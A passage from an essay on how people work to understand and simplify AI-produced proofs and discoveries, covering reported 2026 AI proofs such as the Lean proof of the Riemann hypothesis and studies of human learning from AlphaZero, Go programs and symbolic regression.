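| Decomposition of ideals | Lasker, 97 pages, 1905 | Noether, 43 pages, 1921 | 16 |
| Equations of the fifth degree | Ruffini, over 500 pages and incomplete, 1799 | Abel, 6 pages, 1824 | 25 |
| Smoothing three-dimensional shapes | Abhyankar, about 500 pages, 1966 | Cutkosky, about 40 pages, 2009 | 43 |

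Half of these successes took 25 years or more, and the table leaves out the time people then needed to learn the new version. The quickest was the one in which the simplifier could spend months talking to the method's inventors. Every simplifier in the table was an expert on the subject, even if, like Heaviside, he had no job in it.

A living author can help people understand a hard result but is not essential, which matters because AI results may have no human author to ask. Thurston remembered doubting, as a graduate student, whether some accepted ideas were really established, then finding that he could ask people, who would explain or send him to someone else. But Maxwell died in 1879, five years before Heaviside rewrote his equations, and Newman published long after both discoverers of the original proof were dead. An AI system can also answer questions, though Cohn finds current models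 much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions.

A more important difference may be that somebody always had a strategy in mind before the simplifying began. Heaviside could work from Maxwell's book because Maxwell had written it to explain a theory he understood. Newman inherited a two-stage plan and needed a better second stage. Even one AI proof began with a human strategy. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic released in September 2026, followed an exposition that three mathematicians had written in 1995. Readers who want to know why that theorem is true can read the exposition instead of the code. If an AI system finds its own route to a theorem, people may first have to work out its strategy, which none of the six simplifiers in the table had to do.

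## The AI proofs of 2026 and the effort to understand them

Number theorists have been trying to work out an AI system's strategy since 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their progress tests premise 2 of the simplification argument, that AI's results resemble earlier hard results, and premise 3, that a simpler version exists and can be found. The test is unusually good because nearly every stage has a date.

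Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had found the first pieces of the argument about six weeks earlier. Alpöge published 175,187 files of Lean code and a four-page announcement, but no paper. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the code's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean that people have ever written.

### A day to verify the proof

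The mathematician Andrew Sutherland finished many of the checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that every file compiled without errors. Nanoda, a proof-checking kernel that other programmers had written independently of Lean's own, then accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda also accepted the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo, where it checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems.

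The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November, using four criteria that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The criteria require much the same checks as the Lean Language Reference's routine for untrusted proofs. The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, so specialists had vetted it. The communities used several proof checkers to rule out a bug in any one of them. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

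None of this required anyone to follow the argument. A few days later Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. This hypothesis covers a larger family of functions than the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's code also proves it. Another mathematician had been reading Masullo's draft for months, according to *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Although Masullo wrote for human readers, someone who masters the draft may be learning an argument that fails.

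### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected massive simplification, probably straight away, and for the code it took five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in compact and readable editions. By the next day the compact edition had passed every check Rubinstein ran, including checks by six different kernels.

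The reading times below assume five minutes a line and a 40-hour week, the rate used earlier for the formal part of the four-colour proof.

| Version | Date | Lines | Time for one person to read |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 20 November | 17,000,000 | 680 years |
| Readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 | 12 years |
| Compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 | 3 years |

A dozen people could get through the compact edition in about three months, which was not true of the original. It is still almost six times as long as the 13,000 formal lines that Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas did not have the patience to check by hand in their 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem.

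The compact edition has 794 files. The average file has just under 100 lines in both editions, so the compact one is shorter almost entirely because it has fewer files. That would make sense if the original proved similar things repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that 200 files each prove the same inequality for a different prime. One file that proves it for every prime could replace all 200. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original code, includes a chart of how much each file repeats the one before it in the same directory.

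Some of the original proof's length probably came from careless work that the mathematics never required. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge corrected this three days after the release, saying that he had stretched the text as a joke because he found big numbers funny, and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. He guessed that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary. Sernau's version is more than 200 times shorter than the original, but that reduction is therefore a poor guide to how much a more careful AI proof could be shortened.

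Even 60,000 pages is four times the length of the original classification of finite simple groups.

The readable edition is nearly four times as long as the compact one, presumably because it spells out steps that the compact one leaves to general lemmas and automatic routines. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, a compact file can call a routine in a few characters, while a readable one might explain that the number is 2k for some k, so its square is 2(2k²). If a compact line takes five minutes to understand, the readable edition saves time only if its lines take less than about 75 seconds on average, which seems quite possible. There would have been no reason to produce the longer edition if understanding were simply compression, as Chaitin has it.

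The rewriting supports premise 3, because a small group found a far shorter formal proof within a week. But the group had Claude's help, and people can shorten code with an AI system without learning why the theorem is true. To find out how much anyone understands, we have to look at the guides mathematicians have written for each other.

### How the proof works, as far as people can explain it

According to the Riemann hypothesis, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, except the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The connection with primes is easiest to see through a sum that Naskręcki (2026) plots in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated atlas of the argument.

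Every power of a prime p has weight log p, and every other whole number has weight 0. Let S(y) be the sum of each whole number n's weight times (y/n − 1), for n up to y. Then G(y) = S(y) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For y = 10, the prime powers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 give an S(10) of about 9.11, so G(10) is about 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.84. At y = 10, this allows a difference of about 0.15, and the actual difference is about 0.02.

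A zero in the wrong place would eventually break this pattern. Roughly, each zero with real part σ adds a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y^σ. When y is a million, √y is 1,000, but y^0.75 is about 31,600. A wave from a zero with real part 0.75 would therefore outgrow the limits, however small it was at first. Because waves rise as well as fall, an upper limit on sums like G(y) is enough to rule out such zeros.

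Naskręcki divides the proof into three steps.

1. Arithmetic supplies the upper limit. The proof constructs combinations of sums like G that stay below x^(½+9ε), where ε can be as small as anyone likes. It establishes this for every x in certain windows, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2). One that starts at 10,000 ends at a million, and there are windows as far out as anyone needs.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part above ½ would push the combined sum over the limit somewhere in a window that is far enough out. So there are no such zeros.
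3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero to the left of ½ with one to the right. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left either.

The last two steps are well understood. Anyone who has followed them can work out, for example, what the proof would show if the upper limit were only x^0.6. It would rule out zeros with real part above 0.6 but leave open whether any lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step.

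Alpöge traces that step back to a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in the 1960s for a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, N is at most D/m. With a degree of 100, ten repeats at each solution limit the number of solutions to ten, and twenty repeats limit it to five.

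Mathematicians check a polynomial for repeated zeros by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the proof uses theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and in this proof each lift corresponds to one more repeat. Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts, or about a thousand when x is a million. The atlas also lists results about Galois representations and other advanced tools. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

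### Where the explanations stop

Rubinstein's longer guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, had 164 pages the day after the release and 265 a day later. He restricts the proof to the zeta function and tries to put it in the style of classical number theory. The Riemann hypothesis then follows from a single upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, though he notes what he takes from the Lean code. A reader who trusts that code can still accept the theorem, but the guide's explanation stops at the thirteen hypotheses.

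The most recent guide, from 2 December, is *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It gives a short derivation from an upper limit on an average, and uses the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, which are enough to detect any zero with real part above ½. Holtz also tidies the remaining arithmetic, but says that the paper does not derive the limit itself.

In twelve days, people made the easier part of the proof shorter and clearer, and described more exactly what remains to be explained. They can explain why the hypothesis follows from the upper limit and apply the same reasoning to the other functions in the generalised hypothesis. But none of the three guides explains from start to finish why the upper limit holds, so readers can't yet say what would make that part of the argument fail.

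Some of the newer reading aids need checking themselves. A classifier trained for the interactive map labels each file by area of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's reading of the file only about half the time.

The tools in the outline are evidence for premise 2. Theta lifts and Galois representations are difficult, but people invented them, and a graduate student can learn them from books. Nothing in the outline depends on a concept that people lack. Mathematicians are also interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

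But unlike the historical cases, this one doesn't yet have a human author who can explain all of the work. Heaviside could learn Maxwell's theory from a book by someone who understood it. Alpöge supplied the starting idea and chose the setting, but he says that Claude then got far ahead of him and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. He describes several steps by paraphrasing Claude's summary, and warns that his paraphrase might make no sense. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. Until then, mathematicians can ask him where the plan came from, but they have to ask the model or study the code to understand the technical core.

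Alpöge predicted that short arguments would follow fairly quickly, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling the ideas would take years. Neither has been proved wrong so far. The code shrank within a week, but two weeks is too little time to tell whether explaining the arithmetic will take months or decades.

### Whether a verified proof is enough

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. On 4 December it responded to Alpöge's proof with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls the announcement historic but expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed. It maintains that the principles behind them are still valid and concern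 both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had taken a similar position in September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) expressed hope that analysing the work would produce new human understanding. In the later statement, the institute goes further by treating understanding as a requirement of the process. That could give anyone who wants the prize a reason to help explain the work, which mathematics has usually rewarded poorly.

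A more radical view is that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. They point out that mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and rely on what the community already knows. If a proof's value came from complete formal detail, most published proofs would have little value.

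That is a good reason to want more than Lean code, but a weaker reason to withhold the word "proof". A number theorist whose theorem assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede would need another word for what justifies dropping it. Calling the hypothesis verified but not yet understood keeps what is right in their argument and accepts what the checkers established.

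### Tao's ordering

Alpöge announced two other results on the same day, both about fluids. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao ranked all three by how well people had understood them.

Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They showed that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in it grows without limit in a finite time. They used AI heavily, but released a human-readable proof alongside the Lean version, so mathematicians could start learning from it without waiting for someone else to simplify it.

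Alpöge and Buckmaster give a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can also blow up. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao considers the paper technically readable and its general strategy clear, but says it needs more work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

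It's fairly easy to see why such a flow would blow up. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a copy of a pattern at half the size runs four times as fast and has twice the speed. If the first copy lasts one second, the next lasts a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. Infinitely many copies fit into 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 seconds, and the speed doubles each time. (The real pattern need not shrink by exactly half.)

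Experts could explain this strategy at once because they already expected it to work. The result resembles the historical cases more than the Riemann proof does, since people had the plan before the machine filled in the details. OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes result, from September, raised a different difficulty because its Lean proof does not match its written proof.

Tao put the Riemann hypothesis last because it had only a Lean proof. He expected understanding the proof to take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to talk to.

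### Two experts and a faster algorithm

The smoothest case of distillation so far comes from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A computer can sort the list, then take each number in turn and search for a pair that cancels it, moving inwards from both ends. Each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n². For decades, computer scientists assumed that no method could reduce the exponent 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between every pair of n towns, which takes about n³ steps.

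*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (5 October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refutes both assumptions. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model found the proof. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

In practice the improvement is tiny. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, it saves about one percent of a trillion steps. It matters because researchers had used the assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. One is whether any three of n points lie on a straight line. If each number a is represented by the point (a, a³), three different points lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. A fast way to find such lines would therefore also solve 3SUM quickly, which the 3SUM assumption ruled out.

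Someone who understands this can also say what the new result changes. It removes the reason 3SUM gave for thinking that finding lines must take n² steps. It doesn't provide a faster method for finding lines, because the implication is only that a faster method for lines would give a faster method for 3SUM.

Strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than shortening its code. To improve a bound, people usually need to know which step limits it, and that is close to knowing where the argument would fail. It also helped other readers that two specialists worked on the proof before most people saw it, whereas Alpöge published first and left the explanation for later. The drawback of having specialists work on a proof first is that everyone else has to wait for the result.

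It also helped that the result is an algorithm. People can run it on small lists and watch what it does, even if they are unsure why it is fast.

### Proofs that no short calculation exists

VP ≠ VNP, a theorem that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved with AI on 23 November, gives readers nothing to run. According to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both proofs come with Lean versions. The theorem compares two ways of computing a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column.

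A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but computing the determinant takes only a few thousand steps. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so people can use this operation to turn most of the entries into zeros. This method doesn't work for the permanent, because the same operation can change its value. If every entry of a 2 × 2 table is 1, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 2. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which keeps the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent from 2 to 0.

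This example shows why one shortcut fails. The theorem rules out every shortcut, meaning any method that computes the permanent of an n × n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year in the field, at least for now. Experts could judge its importance quickly because that depends mainly on the theorem's statement, but explaining why no shortcut exists requires understanding a proof. By early December, both proofs were less than two weeks old.

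Having two proofs could help. If they use different ideas, people can choose the easier one to develop. If they share a central step, that step is probably the one to explain first.

### OpenAI's 377 results

The Riemann hypothesis gets more attention than almost any other problem, so its proof shows how quickly people can work on an AI proof when they are highly motivated. OpenAI's October release of 377 results is a better guide to ordinary cases. Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt, while the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance. For many of these results, there may be no one who knows how the argument was supposed to go.

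McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but admitted to understanding none of them. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run his stricter tests on many of the results. So even verification was incomplete more than a month after the release, although computers do most of that work.

People have begun to build on some of the results. One follow-up, *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), addresses whether electrical measurements at the surface of an object determine how well each part of the inside conducts electricity. OpenAI had published a Lean proof of a related theorem, but not of this one. The paper lists other Lean projects that grew out of the release. Two people independently extended OpenAI's bound on the speed of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to every number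 system of a similar kind, and another used one of the new theorems to study a different problem in number theory.

The first of these projects needed the reasoning behind the bound as well as the bound itself. If people did that reasoning rather than leaving it to a model, they transferred an AI result to new cases, which is one of the four abilities. Using a theorem as a step in another proof requires much less, because people only need to know what the theorem says. The list is incomplete, but with only about ten topics, it gives little reason to think that people are working through most of the 377.

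Several of the projects concern the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and other people formalised or refined the argument. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) proves a much weaker limit of 599/600. Its author supplied the idea, an OpenAI model wrote a first proof, and the author then improved it. This weaker result may be easier to explain because a person had a plan from the start.

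About six weeks after the October release, Alpöge's proof reduced the limit to ½ and made all of these a special case. The October proofs might still serve as an easier introduction to the subject, but anyone who had spent those weeks preparing a definitive account of the 7/8 result now had a stronger theorem to explain. In earlier periods, people working to simplify a result usually had years before a stronger one appeared.

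Some people have begun to choose explaining known results over proving new ones. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to solve open problems. Thousands of people signed a letter against it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the two sides then agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. The organisers' list of long, hard proofs includes Feit and Thompson's from 1963, which fills an entire issue of a journal. Teams have 40 hours to find a better proof, and some then spend two months writing it up with mentors.

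## What people have learned from game-playing and scientific models

A mathematician with enough time can read an AI-written proof line by line, but a trained model contains no written argument. People who want a theory from the model have to extract one before they can simplify it, and the model may not contain one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lack. They then taught some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

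For each chess position, AlphaZero's network produces thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers, which is high when the concept is present. To find the weights, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero prefers with one that its search rejected. Suppose each position produces only three numbers. Two successive positions give (2, 1, 5) and (3, 6, 4) in the preferred line, and (2, 4, 1) and (3, 5, 2) in the rejected one. The first number is the same in both lines, and the second is lower in the preferred line at one step and higher at the next. Only the third is higher at both steps, so it gets the weight. With thousands of numbers, the researchers look for the smallest weights that make the sum higher in the preferred line at every step.

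The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they measured how well they could rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. That removed 27.1 percent of the rest, so about 175 out of 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

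Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
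| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters' correct solutions rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the last grandmaster's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 out of 16.) Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

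The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, as 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses totalling 11 puzzles can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the first may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

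One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference in the resulting position was Black's advanced pawn, which left Black's king exposed. White could now come out ahead by giving up the queen for two weaker pieces, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

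Anyone who can follow this knows why the plan works here and when it would fail. The general concept is harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but admit that it may be unclear exactly what its example positions have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise it as people learn to recognise a painter's style. Strevens measures grasp of a concept by the ability to recognise instances, so by his standard they would have some grasp of it, but not yet a theory they could write down for their students.

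Much of what AlphaZero learned is more familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can be detected in its network, even though it never saw a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts in another strong chess network with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain ideas foreign to people, or they might just encode which move to play instead of describing the board.

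### How Go players changed

Go gives a much larger sample, because professionals have recorded their games for decades. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, while players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. In an account reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, and says that the idea is now an accepted part of Go.

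*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For each move, a program compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. If the player's move gives a 49 percent chance and the program's gives 52 percent, the player has lost three points. The average loss was about 3.5 points.

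These losses hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory, when players could study only the moves it had made. They fell clearly after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero appeared. These programs let players try any alternative move and see the program's reply and the new chance of winning. Professionals doing military service without access to the programs did not improve.

The researchers conclude that players learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning, but this overstates what the programs reveal. They show the consequences of moves but not the reasons for them, which players had to work out for themselves. Another, simpler explanation for the delay is that DeepMind had released only a limited number of AlphaGo's games, whereas players with Leela Zero could generate as many examples as they liked.

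The improvement in human Go play is well established. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality stayed almost flat for 66 years and then rose. They also examined the move in each game that first produced a sequence not seen in earlier games. These moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than others, but after 2016 the difference was less than 0.1.

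In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analyzed 749,190 moves and found that players improved and agreed more closely with the AI's suggestions. The review *Computers and chess masters* puts that improvement at about two points in less than two years, and considerably more for younger players.

The 2023 study tested whether players agreed more closely with the programs because they were copying them. About 40 percent of the players' moves matched the program's first choice, and the other 60 percent improved too. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations, situations that a memorised sequence would not cover.

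These results rule out rote learning as the whole explanation, but players could still be imitating the programs in a subtler way, by picking up a shape the program favours and using it in new positions where it is good but not quite the best choice. The 2020 study also found no clear improvement in moves 51 to 140. If players had learned why the programs play as they do, we might expect some improvement there too, though positions at that stage are complicated and rarely resemble one another.

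Go players learned something from the machines that earlier generations hadn't known. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* discusses the view that AI is a kind of encyclopedia giving people access to what other people know. That may fit the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which trained on human games, but later programs learned without human games.

### A strategy short enough to copy

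Records of games don't show what players were thinking, but experimenters can ask them. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) paid 1,155 people to find routes through small networks. Each route had ten moves, each of which won or lost points. A player who avoided losses could win at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who accepted three losses of 50 points could reach moves worth 400, for a total of up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

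A program discovered this strategy in under five minutes of training. Only one of the 600 people in groups without a program discovered it. Another 15 groups included three programs in the first of five generations. Everyone in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that the player might be a program. They watched that player solve four networks and then had to solve new ones alone.

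In nine of these 15 groups, the strategy survived to the last generation, long after the programs had gone. In each generation, about 30 to 50 percent of participants wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. The researchers didn't pass these descriptions on, so participants had to work out the principle from the moves. Many of them could therefore explain the strategy and apply it to new cases. The experiment didn't test whether they would drop the strategy if the large rewards disappeared.

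This strategy can be stated in one sentence, whereas people in pilot experiments failed to learn and pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. That may be why watching a few solutions was enough to learn it, while Go professionals learned little from AlphaGo's published games.

### Finding a formula in the data

Scientists usually want a law as well as good decisions. Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits a table of data. Suppose the table lists each planet's distance from the Sun, a, as a multiple of the Earth's, and the time it takes to orbit, T, in years. A program builds short formulas from a few operations, such as multiplication and square roots, and calculates how far each one is from the data. It keeps the best ones, makes small changes to them and tries again. It also penalizes longer formulas, because otherwise it could keep adding terms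 to fit every measurement error.

| Formula | Mars (a = 1.524) | Jupiter (a = 5.203) |
|---|---:|---:|
| T = a | 1.52 | 5.20 |
| T = a × a | 2.32 | 27.07 |
| T = a × √a | 1.88 | 11.87 |
| Observed T | 1.88 | 11.86 |

The first formula gives periods that are too short and the second gives periods that are too long. Replacing one a in the second formula with its square root gives an almost perfect fit. The resulting formula, Kepler's third law, also gives the right period for Saturn, which is 9.54 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes about 29.5 years to orbit. The search doesn't explain why planets obey this law, but Newton's theory of gravity later did.

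A program called AI Feynman found Newton's law of gravitation in this way, as Battleday and Gershman (2024) describe in *Artificial intelligence for science*. It started with a table of the force between two objects, their masses, their 3D positions and the gravitational constant. The program used the units of measurement to reduce the number of variables. A neural network then helped it find that only the difference between the positions matters. Finally, it split the problem into factors and fitted a simple expression to each.

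Battleday and Gershman object that the table already contained most of the theory. Newton had to realise that masses and positions were the relevant quantities, and that objects could attract each other across empty space. They make the same objection to an older program that "discovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury. Its programmers had chosen those statements with hindsight. They had also allowed a gas to be an ingredient of a solid, which most chemists on the European continent before Lavoisier would not have considered possible.

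### Formulas from inside a neural network

Symbolic regression works poorly with many variables because the number of possible formulas grows so quickly. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues addressed this by first training a neural network and then looking for formulas inside it. They used a graph network, which treats a system as a set of objects and the connections between them. One small network turns the properties of each pair of objects into a few numbers. The model adds these numbers for each object, and another small network turns the total into an acceleration.

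This arrangement resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on an object determines its acceleration. Training also penalised the model for using more numbers than it needed. For objects moving in a plane it used two, which were rescaled mixtures of the two components of the force. Symbolic regression then only had to find a formula for one pair of objects, not for the motion of the whole system. It recovered the correct force laws for simulated springs, electric charges and gravity.

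Cranmer and colleagues also found a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter at one place from the masses of nearby structures. To test it, they withheld the fifth of the data with the highest concentrations. On the training data, the network had an average error of 0.063, and the formula extracted from it had an error of 0.081. On the withheld data, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. This better performance in new conditions is a practical reason to extract a formula even from a model that works well.

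In 2022 Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and others applied the method to 30 years of data on the real Sun, planets and large moons. They gave the model no masses, so it had to estimate these along with the force. The resulting formula was Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. But the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, and had assumed that the force doesn't depend on where in space the objects are or which way they face. The experiment shows that a network can contain a law in a form people can extract, at least when they design the network with a suitable place for it.

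### Good predictions without a law

The orbit study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, described earlier, shows what can happen without such a design. Their model was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It predicted orbits accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces, its answers were nonsense. They too used symbolic regression, which will return a formula for almost any table of data, but the formulas looked nothing like Newton's. The Transmitter describes the model as a patchwork of rules of thumb and points out that nobody could use it to send a rocket to the Moon.

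A model can predict a planet's orbit without a law of gravity because the orbit is an ellipse, and a few earlier positions are enough to determine it. Predicting the path of a rocket that fires its engine halfway through its flight requires knowing the force at each moment, so the shape of past orbits isn't enough.

Vafa's test is indirect, so the model might contain Newton's law in a form that the additional training didn't use. But if so, people couldn't easily extract it either.

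In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that the result depends on how people train the model. After they changed how it represented positions and added noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses properly. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and its internal numbers came to represent Newtonian forces. Both versions could predict orbits, so comparing their accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed which one contained the law.

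### Quantum experiments that led to new concepts

Physicists in Vienna had more success with a program whose designs they could read. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues published Melvin, which assembled lasers, crystals, mirrors and other parts on a simulated optical table. It calculated what each arrangement would do to photons, the particles of light, and reused promising arrangements as parts of larger ones. Melvin designed experiments to produce complicated entangled states, which the physicists had failed to do by hand. In entangled states, the results of measurements on different photons are linked. Dharna and colleagues write that people at first dismissed such computer-designed experiments as impossible, but that later work confirmed them.

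One of the designs led Krenn's group to a general concept, entanglement by path identity. Certain crystals occasionally turn a laser photon into a pair of photons. If physicists line up two such crystals so that the paths of photons from the first run exactly through the second, they can't tell from a pair's path which crystal produced it. If one crystal would give both photons horizontal polarisation and the other would give both vertical, the pair is in an entangled state that combines the two possibilities.

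The group then noticed that they could draw such experiments as graphs, with a dot for each path and a line for each crystal, joining the two paths its photons take. Detecting one photon in every path requires a set of lines that touches each dot exactly once. With four paths, a, b, c and d, there are three such sets: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc. If the crystals in each set give their photons a different property, the experiment produces an entangled combination of three possibilities.

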